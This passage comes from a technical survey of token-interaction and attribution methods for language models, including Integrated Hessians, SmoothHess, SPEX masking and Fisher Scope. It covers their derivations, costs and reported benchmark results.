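This still assigns curvature to the original tokens, but it saves almost no arithmetic because each product passes forward and backward through all the layers. Its main advantage is that the lower layers need only first derivatives, so they can use fast attention kernels that don't support second derivatives. Neither method captures interactions that arise in the lower layers. If an early layer computes x₁x₂ and the upper layers pass the result on unchanged, H_top is zero, although the true interaction is 1.

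### Windows over long prompts

Windowing divides a prompt into overlapping sections and computes the curvature for each separately. With windows of 512 tokens that overlap by half, a 2,048-token prompt has seven windows. Tokens up to 256 positions apart always share a window, but tokens 512 or more positions apart never do, so windowing omits their interactions.

Windows reduce the work for separate per-token probes but increase it for shared probes. One separate probe per token takes 2,048 products over the full prompt. Using windows takes 3,584 products, but each covers a quarter of the length, so the total work is about 44% of the original. With shared probes, one product over the full prompt becomes seven, each over a quarter of the length, which is 75% more work. These figures leave out the part of attention that grows with the square of the length, for which windows save more. Windows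 also reduce peak memory with either type of probe.

This reduction in work requires the model to process each window separately, which changes the function being differentiated as well as the set of blocks. If a name appears in the first window and the question about it in the last, the model may assign the correct answer a high probability from the whole prompt but a low one from the last window alone. The Hessian for that window then describes a different prediction. Running the full prompt and restricting only the probes to a window would preserve the prediction, but each product would still have to run through the rest of the prompt after the probed tokens.

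## Pairwise interactions from second derivatives

The Hessian at the prompt can miss interactions that appear only when tokens change a lot, so two methods use curvature from a wider region. Integrated Hessians integrates second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the prompt. SmoothHess averages the function over random noise added to the input and takes the Hessian of the result. An alternative to both is to mask combinations of tokens and compare the outputs, which requires no derivatives.

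### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own output

Janizek and colleagues start from the fact that an Integrated Gradients score φᵢ(x) is itself a differentiable function of the input. One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients to it and ask how much input j contributed to the score of input i:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ(x))

This requires the derivative of φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. A small change in xⱼ moves the point at fraction α of the path by α times as much, so for i ≠ j

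∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα

The second application averages this derivative over the points x′ + β(x − x′) and multiplies the result by xⱼ − x′ⱼ. At such a point the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ shrinks to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and the inner path visits x′ + αβ(x − x′). With δ = x − x′, this gives

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβδ)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

On the diagonal, the product rule also differentiates the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which adds a first-order term:

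Γᵢᵢ = δᵢ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + αβδ)/∂xᵢ dα dβ + δᵢ² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβδ)/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

Because φᵢ is zero at the baseline, row i of Γ sums to φᵢ(x) by completeness. All the entries of Γ therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′).

The variables α and β enter only through their product, u = αβ. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, their product has density −ln u, so the double integral reduces to a single one:

Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) · ∂²f(x′ + uδ)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ du

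The Hessian's weight, −u ln u, has a total area of ¼ and peaks at u = 1/e, about 37% of the way from the baseline to the prompt. It is zero at u = 1, so the Hessian at the prompt, which a local method would use, has no weight. The first-order term on the diagonal has weight −ln u instead.

The single integral is also easier to compute. Janizek and colleagues use a grid of values for α and β, taken at the right-hand end of each interval. If the second derivative is 1 everywhere, the true integral is 0.25, but a 7 by 7 grid gives 0.327. Using 49 points at the midpoints of equal intervals of u instead gives an answer within 0.1% of the true value. Janizek and colleagues report that about 50 points are enough for most problems and that none needed more than 300.

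The interaction between two tokens is the sum of Γ over the coordinates of both embeddings. A complete table for T tokens takes T × m Hessian-vector products, where m is the number of points on the path. A 512-token prompt in GPT-J with 50 points needs 25,600 products, which take about 17 minutes at the A100's peak speed. Computing the interactions of a single token with all the others takes only 50 products and about four seconds.

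### Kinks and the softplus replacement

The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature between kinks, so every off-diagonal Γᵢⱼ for a logit would be zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, where β controls sharpness, when they compute the explanation. The network does not need retraining. Language models with smooth activations such as GELU do not need this replacement.

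Softplus turns each kink into a narrow bump of curvature. The bump is β/4 high and about 3.5/β wide at half its height, and its area is always 1, the change in slope at the kink. Integrating along a path that crosses the kink therefore captures the whole change, provided that some of the sampled points land on the bump. A larger β keeps the outputs closer to the original network's but requires more points. For one softplus unit with D inputs, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for an error of ε grows at most in proportion to Dβ²/ε.

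This lets the method detect the redundancy in min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1,1), which derivatives at that point cannot be used to detect. The path from (0,0) crosses the kink halfway. With a sharp softplus, each off-diagonal entry is −0.17 and each diagonal entry is 0.67. The off-diagonal entries have the right sign, but they add up to only −0.35, while the actual interaction is −1.

### Half of a pure interaction on the diagonal

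For f = x₁x₂ and a path from (0,0) to (1,1), the cross derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both ¼. The inputs have no second derivatives of their own, but the derivative with respect to x₁ at (u, u) is u, and the first-order term also comes to ¼. All four entries are the same:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Input 2 | ¼ | ¼ |

Each row adds up to ½, as Integrated Gradients requires. But the diagonal receives half of the total even though neither input changes the output by itself (f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 0).

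This happens because the Integrated Gradients score of the first input is x₁x₂/2, which depends equally on x₁ and x₂, so the second application splits it evenly between them. In general, Integrated Gradients gives input i a share aᵢ/n of a product of powers, where aᵢ is the exponent of xᵢ and n is the sum of the exponents. Applying it twice gives the pair (i, j) a share aᵢaⱼ/n².

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage and illustrate it with f = x₁ + x₁x₂². Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 of the term x₁x₂² to the second input alone, although that input has no effect when x₁ is zero. They also found leakage in a small transformer that adds integers, where the method gave a minus sign a self-effect, although a minus sign should have no effect without the number that follows it.

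Whether the split is a fault depends on how one reads the table. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that a gradient-based interaction method is characterized by how it divides such products of powers, and conclude that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. Their alternative, Sum of Powers, assigns all of x₁x₂ to the pair and nothing to the diagonal. Baniecki and colleagues prove that in both methods the terms for an input add up to its Integrated Gradients score, so completeness is not a reason to prefer either one.

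The quarters are therefore a consistent convention for breaking down Integrated Gradients scores. They are misleading if one reads the diagonal as the effect of each token alone, and Janizek and colleagues encourage this reading by calling Γᵢᵢ the main effect of the input. The convention also distorts comparisons between pairs, so ranking token pairs by Γ can put equal interactions far apart. At (1,1), x₁x₂ and x₁x₂⁹ both contain an interaction of exactly 1, but the off-diagonal entries add up to 0.5 for x₁x₂ and 0.18 for x₁x₂⁹.

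Checking the diagonal takes only T + 1 forward passes, one on the baseline and one for each token added to it alone, to measure every token's standalone effect.

Even with leakage, the table distinguishes cases that Integrated Gradients cannot. Take f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a smooth version of exclusive-or. The output is 0 at both the baseline and (1,1), and Integrated Gradients attributes zero to both inputs. Integrated Hessians gives ½ for each diagonal entry and −½ for each off-diagonal entry, which shows that a negative interaction cancelled the inputs' positive effects.

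### Integrated Hessians on text and tabular data

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten random features and a label that was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. After training a network on the data, they removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained, and measured how fast the error grew. They did this for five kinds of interaction, including products, maxima and cosines of sums. They report that Integrated Hessians did best on all five, ahead of the Hessian at the input. In one chart's caption, however, they make an exception for a sampled Shapley Interaction Index, which takes far more computation.

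They also timed the methods on five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 features, computing all pairs for 1,000 samples. Integrated Hessians was slower than most alternatives for the smallest network but scaled better. At 500 features, the Shapley Interaction Index would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours, even with only 200 random samples per estimate.

For text, they compared DistilBERT, a small transformer with a validation accuracy of 0.91, with a convolutional network with an accuracy of 0.82 on film reviews. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" interacted positively. The convolutional network predicted a negative review with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, several negative adjectives interacted positively because each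 further adjective added less to an already negative review. These individual examples do not measure how often the method is right.

The tabular example used 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs, with 1,235 input features. Integrated Gradients ranked the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a negative interaction with another drug, Artemisinin, and separate drug-response data supported this finding (p = 0.0002).

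### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the output of the whole network instead of every ReLU inside it. They define

h(x) = E[f(x + ξ)]

where ξ is Gaussian noise, here with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and use the Hessian of h. Its gradient is the average gradient of f over the noise. To differentiate again, one can move the derivative from f to the Gaussian density, which multiplies the density by ξ/σ². This is a form of Stein's lemma, and it gives

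∇²h(x) = E[ξ ∇f(x + ξ)ᵀ] / σ²

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives, so the formula works for ReLU networks. At the kink of a single ReLU with σ = 1, the gradient is 1 when ξ is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging the product of ξ and this gradient over all ξ gives a curvature of 0.40. In practice, one samples many noise vectors, takes the outer product of each with the gradient at the perturbed input, averages these matrices, and averages the result with its transpose.

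Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with softplus smoothing on a six-layer ReLU network with two inputs. They trained the network to reproduce a function whose cross derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of these values, for nearly every noise level. The softplus Hessian passed through 2.5 only within a narrow range of β, because smoothing each neuron separately does not weight the surrounding region evenly.

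The experiments also covered three small-image datasets (MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR10) and medical breathing measurements. The method modelled logits, internal neurons and softmax probabilities around an input better than a softplus network did. The experiments did not include language models.

Size is the main difficulty in extending the method to them. Torop and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples for a given error, and a short calculation shows how dimension enters. If the input has D coordinates and no gradient is longer than L, each sampled matrix has an average squared Frobenius norm of at most DL²/σ². Averaging n of them leaves a root-mean-square error of at most

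(L/σ) · √(D/n)

A noise vector has length about σ√D. If that length stays fixed as the input dimension D grows, σ must shrink, and the number of samples the bound requires grows as D². The matrix also has D² entries, already 9.4 million for a CIFAR10 image.

Token interactions can be estimated without computing the whole matrix. For each sample, the dot products of each token's edit with its part of the noise and with its part of the gradient give two lists of T numbers, whose pairwise products fill a T × T table. Each sample requires one ordinary gradient and works with fast attention kernels. The sampling error can still be large. Even for a linear function, whose Hessian is zero, every sample contributes a nonzero matrix. Pairing each noise vector with its negative cancels that contribution and turns the two samples into a finite-difference Hessian-vector product along a random direction.

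### Finding interactions by masking

For an actual removal, four forward passes measure the interaction of two tokens exactly:

f(both present) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

The result depends on which other tokens are present. The Shapley-Taylor index averages it over all subsets of the other tokens, with more weight on small subsets. For the function x₁x₂ at (1,1), the index assigns 1 to the pair and 0 to each input alone. Computing it exactly requires running the model on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-token input, which is 16,384 runs for 14 tokens and impossible for a long prompt. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the closed formula for a related index, Faithful Shapley Interaction, also involves every subset.

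Archipelago uses differences of this kind, without averaging over subsets, to detect which tokens interact, and it groups those tokens into sets. A set's score is the output with only that set present minus the output at the baseline.

### Formal languages with known rules

Nobody knows which interactions a language model really uses, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has found the correct ones. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, addressed this by training small networks to distinguish strings that follow a grammar from strings with one altered symbol. The networks reached 100% accuracy, so they must have relied on the grammar, which determines which symbols should interact. Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), includes the same tests.

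In the Identity Rule language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random. In Dyck-2, two types of brackets must be correctly nested, and each bracket should interact most with its partner. The score is the average relative rank of the correct interaction among all of a symbol's interactions. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives about 0.5. The results below are for an LSTM (a recurrent network) with 20 hidden units. Jumelet and Zuidema saw similar results with transformers.

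They then applied the methods to a RoBERTa transformer fine-tuned on CoLA to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They counted an interaction as correct if it linked a word to its parent in a syntactic parse. Group ablation in the table is the change in output after removing both tokens.

| | Identity Rule, zero baseline | Identity Rule, well-formed strings as baselines | Dyck-2, zero baseline | Dyck-2, bracket types swapped | CoLA, zero baseline | CoLA, padding token |
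|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |

The Hessian at the input needs no baseline. It scored 0.93 on the Identity Rule, which involves two fixed positions, but 0.41, below chance, on Dyck-2, which involves nested brackets.

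In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, the choice of baseline often mattered more than the choice of method. On the Identity Rule, Integrated Hessians got a perfect score with well-formed strings as the baseline, and Archipelago got one with corrupted strings. When the baselines were swapped, their scores fell to 0.31 and 0.24. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is therefore too strong for this rule.

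The best baseline for Dyck-2 also benefited from knowledge of the grammar, since changing both brackets of a matching pair to the other type leaves the string well formed, while changing only one breaks it. Natural language has no obvious equivalent. Without this baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index still reached 0.99 when Jumelet and Zuidema filled masked positions with symbols that fit the remaining ones.

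The CoLA results are weaker evidence, because a model can judge grammaticality without a strong interaction between every word and its parent. The sentences had at most 14 tokens so that the Shapley-based methods could run exactly. Jumelet and Zuidema did not have enough compute for the full Hessian of RoBERTa. They did test Integrated Hessians, which scored barely above chance with a padding baseline and well below the masking methods with both baselines.

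### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Newer masking methods avoid testing every pair by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's output as a function of the mask and expand it in a Fourier series:

f(S) = Σ_R (−1)^|R∩S| F(R)

S is the set of tokens left in place, and each set of tokens R has one coefficient F(R). There are 2ⁿ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero. It uses masks that sum the coefficients in groups. When one large coefficient dominates a group, further masks flip its sign in a pattern that identifies its tokens. The patterns come from an error-correcting code of the kind used for noisy communication channels, so the method tolerates some noise from the small coefficients.

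The four Fourier coefficients of x₁x₂ all have magnitude ¼, so this expansion also spreads a pure interaction over single-token terms. The spreading is harmless here because standard formulas convert the coefficients into other indices. For example, the Möbius coefficient of the pair, which measures its pure interaction, is 4F({1,2}) = 1. Integrated Hessians has no such conversion because an entry in its table mixes products with different exponents.

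Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT on film reviews and with Llama 3.2 3B on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. They measured each explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicted the model's output under 10,000 random masks. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, and on long inputs it was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each feature one score. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are flat sets, so they can confirm which sentences matter but not how those sentences combine.

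SPEX takes about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions usually come with large interactions among subsets of the same tokens. On two tasks, more than 80% of the sets obtained by dropping one token from an important interaction were also important. Gradient-boosted trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from the mask, then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. With Llama 3 models on DROP and HotpotQA, it was more faithful than a sparse linear regression with the same number of masks, and the gap grew with more masks. The trees do worse when a large interaction has no important subsets.

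Two studies support this approach. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models were large. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit trees but extract interactions from them much faster. Their method can correct the result for the trees' errors, and it had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including language tasks. The correction helps mainly with small inputs, since its variance grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions.

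### Which side scales better

The table compares the methods for a 512-token prompt in GPT-J, assuming an A100 running at peak speed. A forward pass takes half as many operations as each additional Hessian-vector product. The counts for SPEX and ProxySPEX are based on the settings in their papers.

| | Runs | Time at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian at the prompt, all pairs | 512 products | 20 seconds |
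| Integrated Hessians, 50 points | 25,600 products | 17 minutes |
| Masking every token and every pair | 131,329 forward passes | 43 minutes |
| SPEX | about 35,000 forward passes | 11 minutes |
| ProxySPEX | 9,216 to 36,864 forward passes | 3 to 12 minutes |
| Exact Shapley-Taylor index | 2⁵¹² forward passes | – |

Second derivatives scale better than exhaustive masking because one Hessian-vector product gives a token's interactions with every other token. With 50 integration points, Integrated Hessians takes less arithmetic than masking every pair for prompts longer than about 200 tokens. This fits the timings of Janizek and colleagues, which predate SPEX.

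SPEX and ProxySPEX remove most of that advantage, because their number of runs does not grow with the number of pairs. They are also much easier to run on a large model because they need only forward passes, which can use fast attention kernels and 16-bit arithmetic and store nothing for a backward pass. Forward passes also work through an interface that returns only output probabilities, so Kang and colleagues could apply SPEX to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. Masking measures the effect of actually removing tokens, so saturation between the prompt and the masked input causes no error. It can also find interactions among three or more tokens, while a Hessian contains only pairs.

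For large language models, masking is therefore the better default if a few interactions dominate. When many weak interactions matter, a sparse method discards most of them, while T products still give a complete table of local interactions. Second derivatives also take less compute when the goal is to list the tokens that interact with one chosen token.

A Hessian-vector product can treat a whole sentence as a group, although Baniecki and colleagues add that Hessian methods have no natural way to group tokens. If the vector is the combined edit for that sentence, the product gives the sentence's second-order interactions with every other sentence. Grouping still favours masking, because it reduces the number of pairs to test. For 64 sentences, testing every pair by masking takes 2,081 forward passes, about a third of the arithmetic of Integrated Hessians with 50 points.

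Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues compared their methods with Integrated Hessians, so it is unknown whether Integrated Hessians is more accurate than their methods for the same amount of computation.

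## Fisher information as a substitute for the full Hessian

Nearly all the computation for an exact input Hessian goes into the network curvature term. Fisher information omits that term and measures how far a small change to the input moves the model's whole predicted distribution. It needs only first derivatives, so ordinary backward passes and fast attention kernels are enough. Pramanik and colleagues offer it as an optional replacement for the Hessian in HETA.

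### Why the KL divergence has a simple Hessian

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p be the model's original prediction and p(δ) its prediction after the embedding of token t moves by δ. Then

D(δ) = Σₖ pₖ [log pₖ − log pₖ(δ)]

D is never negative and is zero when the two predictions agree, so it has a minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there must be zero. Calculating the gradient there directly gives −Σₖ pₖ∇log pₖ = −Σₖ ∇pₖ, which is also zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

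Now let h be the final hidden state, W the unembedding matrix that turns h into the logits Wh, and Jₜ the Jacobian of h with respect to token t's embedding. By the chain rule,

∇²D = Jₜᵀ(∇ₕ²D)Jₜ + Σₖ (∂D/∂hₖ) ∇²hₖ

The last sum contains all the curvature of the network. But D is also at its minimum as a function of h, so every ∂D/∂hₖ is zero and the sum vanishes. In the first term, the only part of D that is curved in h is log Σₖ exp(zₖ), whose second derivative in the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. This leaves

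∇²D = JₜᵀFJₜ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

and for small δ the divergence is about ½δᵀJₜᵀFJₜδ. As Liu and colleagues point out, JₜᵀFJₜ is the exact Hessian of the KL divergence at this point.

The same matrix with its sign reversed is token t's diagonal block of the Gauss-Newton term. It is only part of the Hessian of the target log-probability f, because the gradient of f is generally nonzero at the original prompt. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that, for model parameters, the Hessian of the KL divergence also equals the average Hessian of the negative log-probability over outcomes drawn from the model. The identity holds for inputs too, because the network curvature terms average to zero over those outcomes. Fisher information therefore averages over every token the model might have produced, weighted by probability.

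*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) used the same fact to find the small input change that alters a prediction most. This change is the leading eigenvector of the KL Hessian, which the paper found by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian and rescaling the result. A finite difference approximates each product with only one new gradient, because the KL gradient is zero at the original input.

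### Fisher Scope and its companions

Liu and colleagues turn Fisher information into one score per token. The matrix F belongs to the final hidden state, so it is the same for every input token. Its leading eigenvector u₁ is the direction in which a small change to h alters the prediction most. Fisher Scope scores token t as

‖Jₜᵀu₁‖

which is the furthest that h can move along u₁, to first order, per unit of change in the token's embedding. After a forward pass, the program finds u₁, holds it constant and backpropagates from the single number u₁ᵀh. One backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens.

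Power iteration on F finds u₁ without involving the rest of the network. Each step multiplies by W and then by its transpose. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, with 128,256 vocabulary items and 2,048 hidden coordinates, a step takes about a billion operations, less than half as many as a forward pass for one token.

Two companion methods replace u₁ with other directions. Semantic Scope uses the target's row of W, so its score is the gradient norm of the target's logit. In one example, it traced the logit of "liberal" mainly to the word "Columbia" in the prompt. Temperature Scope uses h/‖h‖, the direction of the hidden state. Lengthening h multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution as lowering the sampling temperature does. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for forecasting numbers, where the prediction is a bell-shaped spread over many values, and Fisher Scope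 when several next words are acceptable, as in translation.

The three differ in a small example. Suppose h = (1, 0), and the only two plausible next tokens have unembedding rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). Both logits are 3, so each has probability ½. Input token A can change only the first coordinate of h and input token B only the second, both at rate 1.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | 3 | 1 |
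| Temperature Scope | 1 | 0 |
| Fisher Scope | 0 | 1 |

Changing the first coordinate moves both logits equally and does not change the probabilities, so only B can affect the prediction. Semantic Scope ranks A first because it omits the competing logit. Temperature Scope also ranks A first, because lengthening h leaves tied logits tied.

### Estimating the whole trace

Fisher Scope uses only one eigenvector. With λᵢ and uᵢ for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of F, the trace of a token's complete Fisher block is

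tr(JₜᵀFJₜ) = Σᵢ λᵢ‖Jₜᵀuᵢ‖²

If the embedding moves a distance ε in a random direction, the expected KL divergence is ε²/(2d) times this trace. Fisher Scope's score is the square root of the first term without λ₁, and omitting λ₁ does not affect the ranking because λ₁ is the same for every token. Each additional eigenvector requires another backward pass.

Sampling labels gives an unbiased estimate of the full trace without any eigenvectors. Draw a token k from the model's prediction and compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to embedding t:

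gₜ = JₜᵀWᵀ(1ₖ − p)

where 1ₖ is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Over random draws, the average of (1ₖ − p)(1ₖ − p)ᵀ is the covariance matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. The average of gₜgₜᵀ is therefore JₜᵀFJₜ, and the average of ‖gₜ‖² is its trace. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same estimator for the diagonal of a parameter matrix, and adding up the diagonal entries gives the trace. The label has to come from the model's distribution. Using the actual target every time would give the squared gradient norm of f.

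The estimate can be very noisy for a confident prediction. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Up to a common factor, the squared norm is 0.0001 when the likely token is drawn and 0.98 when the unlikely one is. The mean is 0.0099, and 99% of it comes from draws of the unlikely token. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes almost 10,000 draws. The ranking of input tokens is unaffected in this case, because the choice of drawn token changes all their scores by the same factor. With more than two possible output tokens, different draws can produce different rankings.

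Averaging before differentiating saves most of these backward passes. For a single prompt, one can draw S labels from the model, average their log-probabilities, backpropagate once and multiply the squared norm of the gradient by S. This estimate is also unbiased, because the gradients average to zero over labels drawn from the model, which makes the cross terms zero in expectation. *Sophia* (2023), which introduced an optimizer for training language models, uses this version for parameters and notes that the estimate is never negative. In the two-token example, about 200 passes with many thousands of labels each reach 10% accuracy.

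*Fisher-IRG* (2026), which applies Fisher information to hidden layers, instead uses a truncated set of next tokens and weights them according to the current prediction. Two backward passes would give the exact matrix if only two tokens were possible, but truncation can omit a noticeable part of the trace when there are many unlikely tokens.

### What a Fisher score leaves out

A token's Fisher block is zero whenever Jₜ is zero, so it cannot be used to detect effects that cancel inside the network. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two items and the target's logit exceeds the other's by x₁x₂. At the origin, both items are equally likely and the cross derivative of f is ½, but the Jacobian and the Fisher information are zero. Moving to (1,1) raises the target's probability from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.12. Near the origin, however, the KL divergence grows with the fourth power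 of the distance, so its Hessian there is zero.

Fisher information does detect cancellation among the alternatives. In the earlier example with logits 0, x and −x, the target's gradient is zero at x = 0, but the Fisher information there is 2/3 because the alternatives' probabilities still change with x.

A score for each token also leaves out the off-diagonal blocks JₛᵀFJₜ, which relate two tokens. Approximating them takes little compute, because backward passes for r eigenvectors give the rank-r interaction terms for every pair of edits. But these terms show only whether two edits push the prediction in the same direction. They don't show that "not" changes how the network processes "bad", because that interaction is in the network curvature term.

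Fisher scores have no sign either. A token that supports the target and one that opposes it can get the same score, and so can a token that only shifts probability between two wrong answers. This rules the method out for purposes that need signed contributions. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, explains how masking chosen prompt tokens changes the score of a fixed piece of the response by giving each token a signed contribution, and these contributions add up to the total change.

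### Results on six language models

Liu and colleagues tested the three Scopes on models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA and 1,000 from IWSLT2017, a collection of German-to-English translations of TED talks. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the correct token's log-probability. Their AOPC is the area under these three measurements, and a more negative value is better. Standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02.

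| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated Gradients | Input x Gradient | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, IWSLT | −0.30 | −0.93 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT | −0.25 | −1.35 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
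| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.64 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, IWSLT | −0.41 | −0.91 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.67 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, IWSLT | −0.19 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT | −0.20 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
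| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.43 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT | −0.18 | −1.20 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

The better of Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope beat all three baselines (random removal, Integrated Gradients and Input x Gradient) in 11 of the 12 settings and tied with the best baseline in the other. Temperature Scope did worse than the best baseline in three of the six translation settings. Fisher Scope was more consistent, but its median lead over the best baseline was only 0.04.

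The 0.04 difference between Fisher Scope (−1.32) and Input x Gradient (−1.28) on LLaMA-3.2 1B is small. Dividing each score by 0.15, the width that the three fractions span, gives an average change in log-probability of −8.8 for Fisher Scope and −8.5 for Input x Gradient. Both methods choose tokens whose removal makes the correct answer thousands of times less likely.

The larger leads were on LAMBADA, where Temperature Scope led by 0.14 and 0.16 with the Qwen models and Fisher Scope led by 0.11 with both Gemma models. On Gemma-3 4B's translations, Integrated Gradients tied with Fisher Scope to two decimal places and beat Temperature Scope by 0.21. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may affect the methods differently, but leave the question open.

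Elsewhere, Integrated Gradients often did much worse than Input x Gradient. Liu and colleagues blame the all-zero baseline. Near the start of the path, the embeddings don't resemble real text, gradients are large, and most of the attribution goes to the first few tokens. With 20 steps, the method also takes about 20 times as much computation as a Scope.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates that the best and worst attainable AOPC depend on the model, so the values of −1.81 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.17 for LLaMA-3.2 3B do not show which model has the better explanations.

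On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, using 256 eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix instead of one improved AOPC only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes. For one short translation prompt on an RTX A4000 GPU, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. The two should take about equally long by operation count, so this single timing is a poor guide to long prompts.

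### Why ignoring the target might not hurt

Fisher and Temperature Scope never use the correct answer, yet they did well on a test that measures its probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that most influence the whole distribution also drive each specific prediction within it, and that influence on the distribution is a more reliable guide than the sensitivity of a logit.

The experiment does not test that explanation on its own, because the target-specific methods all explain the raw logit, while AOPC measures the log-probability. A token can raise the logits of the target and its competitors together, as token A did in the example above. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) makes the same point about image classifiers, where evidence for "locomotive" lowers the probability of "passenger car".

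Image experiments suggest that this mismatch can matter a lot. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a comparison between logit gradients and a contrastive version that subtracts the competing classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The contrastive version is m in the earlier notation, so it has the same direction as the gradient of f. Across nine ImageNet networks, small image changes along the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while small changes along the contrastive gradient raised probability and accuracy. In a second test, they blurred everything except the regions that supported a bird classifier's second choice. This raised that class's share of the top two classes' probability from 0.29 to 0.46 when the regions came from logit gradients, and to 0.76 when they came from gradients taken after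 the softmax.

However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the gap between explaining logits and explaining probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. In a language model, this gap probably depends more on the number of plausible next tokens than on the size of the vocabulary.

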